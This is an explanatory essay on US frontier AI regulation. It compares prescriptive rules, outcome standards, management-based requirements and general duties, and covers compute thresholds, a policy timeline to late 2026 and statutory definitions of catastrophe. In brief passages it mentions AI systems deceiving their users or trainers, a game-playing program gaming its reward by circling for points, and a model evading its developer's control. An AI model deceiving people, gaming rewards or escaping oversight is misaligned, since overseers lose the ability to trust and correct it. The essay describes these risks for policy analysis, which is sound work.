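# Rule-based and outcome-based AI regulation in the United States, and the dispute over how strict it should be

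## The form of a requirement and how strict it is

Governments can regulate the risks of artificial intelligence with rule-based or outcome-based laws. A rule-based law names the safeguard that a company must adopt, such as a particular test before release. An outcome-based law names a result that the company must reach or avoid, and lets the company choose the method. Since 2023, American legislators have argued over which approach suits the most capable AI models. That argument has become mixed up with another about how much the law should demand of AI companies at all, and in US debate "outcome-based" is often a euphemism for "light". But the form of a requirement doesn't determine how strict it is. A government can write a rule that is trivial to follow or an outcome standard that no company can meet.

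### Frontier models and the authorities that can regulate them

Most of the dispute concerns frontier models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced systems of the day. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The company that trains a model is called its developer. Training takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten US firms build such systems. Because the most advanced systems change over time, lawmakers usually identify frontier models with a compute threshold, a number of training operations (often 10^26) above which a law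 applies.

The worry is that such systems may act with little supervision, deceive the people who use or train them, or help someone carry out a large cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2025 that people still disagreed about how to measure these risks and when they would arise. They thought early regulation should mainly aim to reduce that uncertainty.

Several authorities can shape what developers must do. Congress passes statutes that apply nationwide. Federal agencies write more detailed rules, but only within powers that Congress has given them, and Congress has not yet created a regulator for frontier models. The president can issue executive orders that direct the agencies using powers in existing statutes, but a later president can revoke them. States pass their own statutes, which Congress can override (called preemption). Courts decide what a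 broad duty such as "reasonable care" means in a given case.

All of these bodies can issue binding commands, and the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* reserves the word "regulation" for such commands. By that definition, the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers made to the White House in July 2023 were not regulation, whatever their practical effect.

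### Four forms of regulation

That framework comes from a chapter of *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a 2018 report from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. The report drew its cases from pipelines and offshore oil. An earlier scholar had summarized dozens of schemes for classifying regulation, many of which used different names for the same thing. The report's committee replaced these labels with two distinctions.

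One distinction is between means and ends. A regulator can require an action, such as fitting a certain valve, or a result, such as keeping emissions below a certain level. The other is between narrow and broad requirements, which the committee calls "micro" and "macro". A narrow requirement concerns one link in the chain of causes that leads to harm, and a broad one concerns the harm itself. US car regulation has both narrow and broad requirements. The federal highway safety agency has issued hundreds of narrow standards on things like lights, braking and stability, each addressing part of the problem of crashes. For fuel economy, the same agency sets an average that a manufacturer's fleet must reach, and leaves weight, engine size and aerodynamics to the manufacturer.

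Crossing the two distinctions gives four forms.

A **prescriptive rule** is narrow and concerns the means a company uses, such as the grade of steel in a pipeline or the interval between equipment inspections. An inspector can easily see whether a company has complied. But if a better method comes along, the company must keep using the old one until the regulator grants a waiver or changes the rule.

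An **outcome standard** requires a specific result. The regulator might limit sulfur dioxide emissions, or require that everyone can leave a building within a set time. Companies can look for the cheapest way to comply, but somebody has to measure the result, and in some fields measurement is expensive or unreliable.

A **management-based requirement** is broad and concerns means. The company must analyze its own risks, write a plan to control them, carry it out and revise it periodically. The committee points out that this is also prescriptive, because the company may not substitute another activity for the planning. The regulator does not specify which safeguards the plan must contain or how much risk may remain. This form suits dangers that are hard to measure, and it depends on officials who can tell a good plan from a bad one.

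A **general duty** is a broad requirement about outcomes. The standard example is the federal workplace safety law, which requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious injury. Liability for oil spills is another example. A general duty directly targets the harm the public cares about, but companies may discount it because they do not expect an accident or because bankruptcy limits what they would pay.

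These categories overlap. The fuel-economy requirement has an aim as broad as a general duty, but it includes a number that officials can check, so in practice it works like an outcome standard. A US court made a similar point in 1988 when it said that requiring that a driver can see in the dark is not very different from requiring headlights (quoted in Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019, *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*).

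Everyday labels don't fit this scheme well. The committee found that people use "performance-based" for both outcome standards and management-based requirements. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) treats this usage as mislabeling. The committee also found that "prescriptive" tends to have negative connotations and "performance-based" positive ones. Federal policy has encouraged this preference. In 1993 President Clinton told agencies to specify performance objectives where they could, and later administrations kept the instruction. The White House budget office's guidance calls performance standards "generally superior to engineering or design standards". A politician who describes a bill as outcome-based therefore gains some approval for it regardless of what it requires.

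Writers on AI often speak of rules and principles instead. Schuett and colleagues distinguish the two by how detailed they are. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. In AI, their example of a rule is a duty to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before release, and their example of a principle is "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". They note that other authors have called principle-based regulation performance-based, outcome-based, goal-based or management-based, so the term can cover three of the four forms. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, divide the field differently. Their "guardrails" include both prescriptive rules and outcome standards, and their "leashes" are management-based requirements. An outcome standard is therefore on the flexible side of the first division and the rigid side of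 the second. Both placements are defensible, because an outcome standard leaves the method free but fixes in advance what will count as safe. Coglianese and Crum doubt that regulators can fix this in advance for a technology with so many uses.

### One danger, written eight ways

Strictness means how much a requirement demands and how heavily the government enforces it. To see how it varies within each form, suppose lawmakers want to address the single danger of a model helping someone without specialist training make a biological weapon. The requirements below are hypothetical.

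| Form | Light version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | With each new model, the developer publishes a statement of whether it tested for help with biological weapons. | Before release, the developer runs a test protocol that the government wrote, removes listed virology data from the training set and screens every user request about dangerous pathogens. |
| Outcome standard | On a test that the developer designs, the model refuses most direct requests for help. A developer whose model falls short reports the fact. | In a trial that government evaluators run, novices with the model do no better on tasks that stand in for weapon-making than novices with a search engine. The developer may not release a model that fails. |
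| Management-based requirement | The developer writes a plan for biological risk, posts it online and reviews it once a year. No outsider assesses it. | A regulator approves the plan before training begins, and outside auditors check every quarter that the developer follows it. If it does not, development stops. |
| General duty | The developer takes reasonable care to prevent such misuse. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the penalty has a low cap. | The developer pays for all harm from an attack that its model materially aided, however careful it was, and must carry insurance against that liability. |

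The requirements in the light column would be a minor burden for a large company. Any requirement in the strict column could force it to give up a product, and the last could put it out of business. The disclosure rule dictates an exact act, which is about as prescriptive as a requirement can be, but it is among the cheapest to follow. The strict outcome standard lets the developer use any safeguard, but it can keep a finished model off the market indefinitely.

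Current bills in Congress also show that the form of a requirement doesn't determine how strict it is. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft SAFE AI Act, which would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The paper calls the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of three serious bills. That bill has no binding federal safety standards, but it would also let the government block dangerous models.

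Rules that let companies choose their own methods can still be a heavy burden, as regulation of older industries shows. Montgomery and colleagues, who generally favor performance standards, cite the Environmental Protection Agency's limits on nitrogen oxides from engines. The agency wanted manufacturers to choose how to cut emissions, but to make the limits checkable it added layer after layer of testing requirements. Manufacturers now employ teams of engineers to understand them. Regulators can also set a target that no existing technology meets, to force companies to invent technology that does.

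Form still affects what strictness can achieve. Nobody can directly measure whether a model would cause a biological attack, so even the strict outcome standard relies on a substitute task, and it protects people only as well as that task predicts the real risk. The strict general duty may deter less than its wording suggests, because damage from an epidemic could exceed everything the developer owns. A detailed prescriptive rule depends on the government knowing which safeguards work.

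Regulators seldom rely on one form of requirement. The National Academies found that management-based safety requirements usually operate alongside narrower ones for particular sources of risk. California's SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety plans and imposed a duty of reasonable care. It therefore makes more sense to classify each requirement by its form and strictness than to classify a whole law.

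### Before or after harm

Whether a requirement operates before or after harm is a separate choice from whether it is a rule or a duty, though people often assume that rules operate before harm and duties after it. The choice of timing is mostly about enforcement. Schuett and colleagues list licenses, compulsory insurance and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) among the measures that come before harm. Fines, lawsuits and orders to take a system off the market come after a company has failed to comply.

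A requirement of any form can be enforced before or after harm occurs. An inspector can cite an employer for breaching the general workplace duty before anyone gets hurt. A legislature could also require a filter for biology questions but never have anyone inspect it, so that a missing filter is discovered only in court after an attack. Liability also changes behavior before harm occurs. The National Academies committee gives the example of maintenance staff who put out wet-floor signs. It is less clear how far this applies to catastrophes, and the committee doubted that penalties after the event would be acceptable as the only control on them.

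### Models, uses or companies

Lawmakers must also decide what triggers a requirement, and Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish three options. Model-based regulation applies when a model has some property, usually a large amount of training compute. Use-based regulation applies when someone uses AI for a particular purpose, such as hiring. Entity-based regulation, which they favor, applies when a company has certain characteristics. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI.

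Their case against relying on models is partly that compute is a poor and aging proxy for danger, and partly that some risks do not lie in any single model. A developer might let a rival state steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. In another example, which bears on biological weapons, one model is a highly capable autonomous agent but lacks sensitive biological data, while a weaker model has some of that data. Each might pass a test by itself but be dangerous when used with the other.

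The authors dispute the common view that use-based regulation burdens innovation less. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions with a "material impact" on access to services such as banking or to opportunities such as employment. On their reading, a company might have had to write an assessment just for advertising a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users can also do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people.

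Companies change more slowly than models. The authors compare AI developers with banks. A drugmaker's actions do not usually make a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. US law therefore regulates drugs mostly as individual products and banks mostly as institutions.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that developers might split themselves into smaller firms to stay under the spending threshold. But courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one, and with so few frontier developers, a split would be easy to spot. The second, harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this. The problem is serious for biological weapons, since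 a cheap model that gives effective help would be dangerous whoever built it.

None of this settles how strict the law should be, and Ball and Ramakrishnan decline to choose. They say their approach could include anything from disclosure duties to the constant government oversight that nuclear plants face, with chief risk officers and independent auditors in between.

### Timeline of US policy, 2023 to December 2026

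- **July 21, 2023:** Leading AI developers make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- **September 2023:** Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley propose licensing for advanced AI models.
- **October 30, 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which includes reporting requirements for the largest models.
- **September 29, 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047.
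- **January 20, 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **July 1, 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **July 23, 2025:** The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- **September 29, 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- **December 11, 2025:** Trump signs an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
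- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026).
- **July 23, 2026:** House members introduce the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
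- **August 2026:** The White House finalizes a voluntary framework for testing models but does not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
- **September 29, 2026:** The White House unveils a "super intelligence" executive order and an industry accord, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026); six companies sign the voluntary accord, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
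- **October 2026:** The president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, starts work and tells developers to report incidents, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).
- **Early December 2026:** The task force sets December 31 as the deadline for developers to hire external safety auditors, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).
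- **Early December 2026:** Congress has three serious frontier AI bills before it, by the count of Hashim and colleagues: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act.

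## Rules that prescribe specific safety measures

Under a prescriptive rule, the regulator chooses a safeguard, the company puts it in place, and an inspector checks that it is there. Suppose a regulator wants to stop thieves from copying a frontier model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. It could require the company to have two employees approve every transfer of the weights and to log each one. The company changes its access system to comply. The inspector then reads the log and attempts a transfer with only one approval to check that the system blocks it. No one has to estimate how likely a theft is or how much harm it would cause.

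Under a rule that prescribes a specific safeguard, a developer knows before it acts whether it is complying, and an inspector doesn't need much expertise in AI. Every developer must meet the same requirement, so none can undercut its rivals by skipping the safeguard. Presidents have told agencies for decades to prefer performance standards, but Montgomery and colleagues suggest that agencies may keep writing prescriptive rules because they are easier to analyze, monitor and enforce. Some companies like these rules too, and small firms in particular may prefer an exact instruction to the expense of working out their own method.

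A rule that names a technology does not treat all companies equally, because it gives the seller of that technology a guaranteed market and favors firms whose systems already suit the rule. Companies therefore have a reason to lobby over the wording. Rules for frontier AI carry this risk because the officials drafting them would probably have to ask the largest developers which safeguards work.

Under such rules, the regulator makes the technical choice but usually knows less than the company does, and if it chooses badly, every company has to make the same mistake. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging a developer's practices than at writing detailed rules for them. They also warn that specific rules encourage box-ticking, where a company satisfies the wording and stops thinking about the danger. In the example of the weights, the second employee might approve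 every request without reading it, and the log would still show full compliance.

Agencies sometimes soften a rule with an equivalency clause, which lets a company use another method that works just as well. Montgomery and colleagues doubt that this fully solves the problem. The company has to search for an alternative without knowing whether the agency will accept it, so it will probably innovate less than under a true performance standard.

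### When a rule is worth writing

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyzed when the research needed to write a rule is worth its cost. In Kaplow's terms, lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides afterwards what a standard, such as "take reasonable care", requires. His "standard" is close to a general duty. He would count a numerical emissions limit, which is an outcome standard, as a rule because the regulator sets the number in advance.

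Rules typically cost more to create. Standards typically cost more to use, since each company must work out what the standard demands of it, and a judge must do the same for past conduct if there is a dispute. A simple formula captures this trade-off. Let F be the cost of writing the law and c the cost of applying it to one case, with r for a rule and s for a standard. Over n cases the rule costs F_r + n × c_r, and the standard costs F_s + n × c_s. The rule is cheaper when

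n > (F_r − F_s) / (c_s − c_r)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rule costs $10 million to write and a standard $1 million, while each case costs $0.1 million under the rule and $1 million under the standard. The rule costs $9 million more to write but saves $0.9 million per case, so it pays for itself after 10 cases. If technology changes so quickly that the regulator has to write four versions of the rule, at $10 million each, the rule costs $39 million more to write and pays for itself after about 43 cases.

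*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. With the five to ten US firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan count, that makes roughly 5 to 20 runs a year. Even at 5 runs a year, a rule that lasted would repay its cost within about two years. If the regulator had to issue a new version every year, the number of runs would determine whether a rule or a standard was cheaper. Over four years, 20 runs would cost $42 million under the rule and $21 million under the standard, while 80 runs would cost $48 million under the rule and $81 million under the standard. The small size of the industry therefore doesn't defeat the case for rules by itself, though it might if the rules had to be rewritten every year.

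The result also depends on what counts as a case. A duty that applies to each training run comes up rarely, while one that applies to each transfer of weights or each safety incident could come up many times a year at a single company.

The formula leaves out much, including the second half of Kaplow's argument, which is about behavior. When people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to act on it than on a standard whose content they will learn only later. This favors rules, especially for harms that no court can undo. Precedent favors standards, because after a few decisions everyone knows roughly what "reasonable care" means, and the cost per case under the standard falls. The formula also assumes the costs are known, although a developer knows far better than any official what a safeguard would cost it, and may have reasons not to disclose this.

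The formula's largest omission is the harm that regulation is meant to prevent. The figures above are in millions of dollars, while recent US bills define a catastrophe as $1 billion in damage or at least 50 deaths or serious injuries. A slightly better safeguard could therefore be worth more than all the savings on lawyers and inspectors. The formula is useful for choosing between a rule and a standard when both would protect people about equally well, but there is seldom reason to assume this in AI.

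### When a legal definition stops serving its purpose

Rules often regulate a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for what lawmakers care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the research organization Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examines what happens when a proxy fails. Its name comes from AI safety research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would collect them by finishing the race. The program instead learned to score more by driving in circles, hitting other boats and occasionally catching fire. In law, misspecification means that a rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose.

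A proxy can fail by covering too little. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which added royalties to the price of digital recording equipment. The law was obsolete in less than six years. Legislators expected digital audio tape to become the normal household format, and they wrote a detailed definition of a digital musical recording that excluded anything stored on a computer hard drive. Record companies later sued the maker of an early MP3 player, and the court held that the Act didn't apply because the device copied its files from a hard drive.

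A proxy can also cover too much. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the first in the country, defined "autonomous vehicle" so loosely that the term included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and replace it with one that defined the term in more detail.

The closest precedent for AI is the control of supercomputer exports. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of any computer that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercial machines soon passed that speed, and the restriction began to hurt American manufacturers without keeping such computers from anyone. Officials raised the limit to 1.5 billion in 1994, 7 billion in 1996 and 12.3 billion in 1999, and then three times in 2000, ending at 85 billion. By then engineers could link many cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers.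 Raising the limit had accounted for faster machines, but no limit on the speed of a single machine could control clusters. The government did not replace the measure until 2006.

The article presents these case studies as representative, but they are better evidence of how technology laws go wrong than of how often. Proxies can still be useful. A speed limit forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is easy to follow and enforce. The article recommends that legislators require regular reviews, let agencies update rules quickly, and state each rule's purpose in its text so that courts can interpret the proxy accordingly. It acknowledges that agencies often treat existing review requirements as a formality.

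### The compute threshold

The compute threshold is the best-known proxy in AI law. It triggers requirements and is not a safeguard, but it is a rule in Kaplow's sense, with the typical strengths and weaknesses of one.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 brought the threshold of 10^26 operations into US policy in October 2023, using it to decide which models developers had to report. No company had yet trained a model with that much computation. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, also from LawAI, puts the most capable models of the time at 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. A Biden official said the administration wanted to exclude existing models but cover the next generation, according to an article published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023). The European Union chose 10^25 for its AI Act. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) compared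 the two thresholds by training cost. Very few US companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many had spent more than $10 million, so he predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected.

Critics called the 10^26 threshold arbitrary. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model of that size, as ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reported. Any specific number is somewhat arbitrary, but lawmakers had practical reasons to use computation. It correlates with capability and outsiders can verify it, according to earlier work cited in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025). A developer can also estimate the total before training begins, but usually can't measure a model's capabilities until training is finished. Developers and officials still need to agree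 on how to count computation, including whether to count failed runs.

The weakness of compute thresholds is that they use computation as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and either proxy can fail. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* criticizes the second proxy, pointing out that bias, disinformation and unreliable answers often come from models far below the thresholds. That is a good reason not to use a compute threshold in a law about hiring software. It is a weaker objection to thresholds in laws aimed at preventing catastrophes, for which capability matters more.

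The link between computation and capability has weakened quickly because better algorithms and training data reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies different rates to a model that once needed 10^26 operations.

| Yearly reduction | Source of the rate | Operations needed two years later |
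|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Low end of the range in *The Closing Window* | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10 times | Best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10^24 |
| 60 times | MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The estimates vary widely because the data are thin. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the models that reached each level of a capability index with the least computation, fitted a trend at each level and averaged the trends with weights that the author chose by judgment. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 times a year from the falling price of running models, a related but different quantity. The author at Epoch AI, a research group, gives an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times and says the evidence "looks pretty shoddy". The author also notes that some improvements help large training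 runs more than small ones. If so, a small developer gains less than these rates imply. Even at the lowest rate, though, the computation needed to match a 10^26 model falls almost to the EU's threshold in two years.

Developers can also copy capability from one model to another through distillation, in which they train a new model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities using 3% of the training computation. A distilled model could therefore fall under a threshold that the original exceeds.

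A model can also use more computation after training to do better on a hard problem, either by reasoning at length or by producing many answers from which a program selects the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these techniques can change a model's risks without more training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every threshold regime it surveyed relies on training computation, and none imposes a duty based on the computation used to run a model. This looks a lot like the way clusters defeated the supercomputer controls.

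*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training computation and running computation, which would track capability better. But users decide how much computation to spend on a problem, often long after release, so the combined measure would lose one of the main attractions of the original, that a developer can calculate it before training. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) considers another idea, "effective compute", in which officials multiply the actual computation by the gain in efficiency since some base year. The threshold would then adjust automatically, but only if officials could agree on the gain, and Epoch AI's interval for a single year spans a factor of 25.

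Legislators must also decide whether a threshold should cover the leading companies or every model above a fixed level of danger. Covering only the leading companies means raising the threshold as computing power gets cheaper and more firms can afford 10^26 operations, while covering every dangerous model means lowering it as training becomes more efficient. A threshold that stays at 10^26 will eventually cover models that are no longer exceptional and miss smaller ones that are dangerous. The two aims did not conflict in 2023, because no model had crossed the threshold. *The Closing Window* adopts the second aim and concludes that governments must keep lowering the threshold. It accepts that they cannot do so forever, because a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model.

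In May 2024, California's SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. The second test would have covered efficient models trained with less computation. Within a few months, after complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed that test and required a training cost above $100 million in addition to the 10^26 operations. The cost requirement could only narrow the bill's coverage, exempting more models as computation became cheaper. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but changing the $100 million threshold would have required a new statute.

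Other added criteria concern the company. SB 53, which California passed a year later, reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while Ball and Ramakrishnan would use research spending. A revenue threshold exempts small firms from those duties, but revenue is also a proxy, and a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could have a dangerous model and hardly any revenue. In comments on a draft California report, LawAI preferred combining compute thresholds with other measures over using thresholds based on the developer. It also expected any threshold to become obsolete, so it wanted definitions that officials could update quickly and easily.

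Federal agencies can act quickly when they choose to. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified its chips to fall just within the limits. A year later the department banned the modified chips too, under a rule that took effect in less than a week. Normally an agency must publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them, which takes from several months to several years. *Legal Considerations* adds a newer obstacle, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress would therefore be wise to explicitly grant the power to redefine "frontier model". Even then, a power to change the training-computation threshold might not let the agency use a different measure, and changing the threshold was not enough to save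 the supercomputer controls.

### Measures that regulators could prescribe now

Compute thresholds are a hard test for prescriptive rules because compute is a very indirect measure of the danger that worries officials. For some safeguards, what officials would check is much more closely tied to the danger. Schuett and colleagues would begin with broad principles and move toward rules over time, but they accept that lawmakers could already write some requirements as rules.

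Securing model weights is probably the best candidate for a rule that prescribes specific measures. Access limits, transfer logs and two-person approval come from ordinary computer security and work in much the same way however a developer trained the model, so more efficient training does not make them obsolete. The alternatives are also weak. A regulator can't easily enforce a standard of "no thefts", because a skilled thief may leave no trace, and a lawsuit can't retrieve a copy that is already abroad. If the rule turns out to be unnecessary, the developer has lost some staff time. But a rule that named one security product could become as outdated as the law on audio tape. Attackers can also read a published list of safeguards, so such a list should be the minimum that a developer does.

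Reporting deadlines also suit a specific rule. It matters little whether a developer has three days or four to report a serious incident, but everyone benefits from knowing the deadline, and a duty to report "promptly" would invite an argument each time. Defining a serious incident is harder, because a narrow definition would miss warning signs and a broad one would give officials too many trivial reports. Even so, the reports would give the government some of the knowledge it lacks, including what it needs to write better rules. Duties to keep test records, or to notify the government before a very large training run, have similar advantages.

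A regulator can sensibly require every frontier developer to test for dangerous capabilities before release and to keep the results, but fixing the exact test in law is riskier. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how companies now organize development around public benchmarks and safety audits, which lose their value as developers optimize for them. It argues that the usual response, replacing each spoiled test with a better one, treats a general problem as a series of local ones. A statute that required testing but left the protocol to an agency would at least let officials replace a spoiled test without waiting for the legislature.

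## Standards that set a result and leave the method open

Montgomery and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, divide an outcome standard into a requirement, a criterion and a test. For a coal plant, the requirement might be to keep the air downwind safe to breathe. The criterion is a limit on the sulfur dioxide leaving the chimney, and the test is a monitor inside it. The plant can stay under the limit by burning cleaner coal, washing the exhaust or running for fewer hours.

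Some of these standards leave much more open than others. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), a summary of a Harvard workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen government agencies, gives the example of plants growing beside a railway. A loose standard requires the railroad to stop them from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while a tight one requires a gap of at least three feet from the track. Regulators can base a numerical limit on how much risk is acceptable or on what existing technology can achieve. For frontier AI, a limit based on what the best developer already achieves might leave a lot of risk, and one based on acceptable risk might be impossible for any developer to meet.

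The main argument for leaving the method open is that each company can pick the one that is cheapest for it, and switch to a better one without asking for a waiver. Outcome standards also require officials to state what they are trying to achieve. Some workshop participants described prescriptive rules as a possible "fig leaf", because nobody may have checked how much safety the prescribed equipment provides. These advantages are attractive for AI, whose developers are still inventing their safety methods.

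There is little evidence for these advantages. The workshop's organizers searched the literature and asked colleagues around the world, but found no systematic study comparing outcome standards with other forms of regulation. Fourteen years later, Coglianese still called the case for outcome standards largely theoretical in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017).

### Measuring the result in time

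An outcome standard works only if someone can measure the result while there is still time to act on it. Smokestack emissions meet this condition. A monitor records them continuously, so officials can spot a breach soon after it begins and order the plant to fix it. The monitor then shows whether the repair worked.

If harm is frequent enough, regulators can correct a badly designed test. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, an essay by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of air bags. US regulators first tested them with crash dummies the size of an average man. Air bags that passed turned out to endanger children and smaller adults, so the government wrote a better test, which still left the design of the air bag to manufacturers.

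For rare and catastrophic events, as Coglianese and Nash point out, regulators have to predict performance rather than wait to observe it. If officials learn whose safeguards were inadequate only after an AI-assisted epidemic, the standard has already failed. Making developers pay after the harm might deter carelessness, but it would not help officials identify which model to stop beforehand.

Predictions depend on assumptions. An engineer who simulates a fire must assume how people react to an alarm, and someone must decide what temperature is acceptable in a burning building. One workshop participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company reads its own models and data too favorably. An AI developer with a finished model and impatient investors would be tempted to do the same. Nuclear regulators use probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the ways an accident could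 happen and estimates the likelihood of each. Participants disagreed about whether this method needs plentiful data or is most useful when data are scarce. Engineers assessing a pump can consult the failure records of similar pumps, but nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted weapons.

### What US laws count as a catastrophe

American legislators have largely settled on one definition of the outcome they want to avoid. The text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

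- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Illinois adopted a "virtually identical" definition in 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York first set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries but switched to California's wording in March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The European Union's approach is broader and includes damage to infrastructure, rights and the environment, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

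SB 53's wording excludes many events that most people would call catastrophic. The events below are hypothetical, and the answers apply that wording to them.

| Event | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| A model coaches a novice through making a pathogen, which seriously injures 60 people. | Yes, if the risk was foreseeable. |
| A model helps with ten unrelated biological attacks, each injuring 40 people. | Probably not. No single incident passes 50. |
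| A criminal directs a model step by step through a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property. | Probably not. A human was overseeing the model. |
| A model's cyberattack, made without human oversight, wipes $50 billion off share prices but does little other damage. | No. Lost share value is excluded. |
| A model repeats weapon instructions already available on public websites. | No. Publicly accessible information is excluded. |

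The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* would narrow one of these gaps by adding cyber weapons to the kinds of weapon that count.

SB 53 does not specify who must be able to foresee the risk. A court would probably ask what a reasonable developer could have foreseen, so a developer could not avoid responsibility by declining to look for risks. The word "material" is harder to interpret because the definition quantifies the harm but not its probability, and a one-in-a-million chance of 51 deaths is very different from a one-in-ten chance. An outcome standard that officials could check would need to specify both the size of the harm and its probability.

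Causation is also difficult to establish, because in many scenarios a person uses the model to do harm. A terrorist might rely on a model, a textbook and a careless laboratory supplier. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version of the state's RAISE Act, set a test for such cases. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the other person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. Better design, security or safety procedures also had to be capable of preventing or reducing the harm. A developer could have argued that terrorism was a possible but not a probable consequence of releasing its model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that California's "materially contribute" test is looser and lacks those qualifiers. Under either wording,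 someone must judge how far the attacker would have got without the model.

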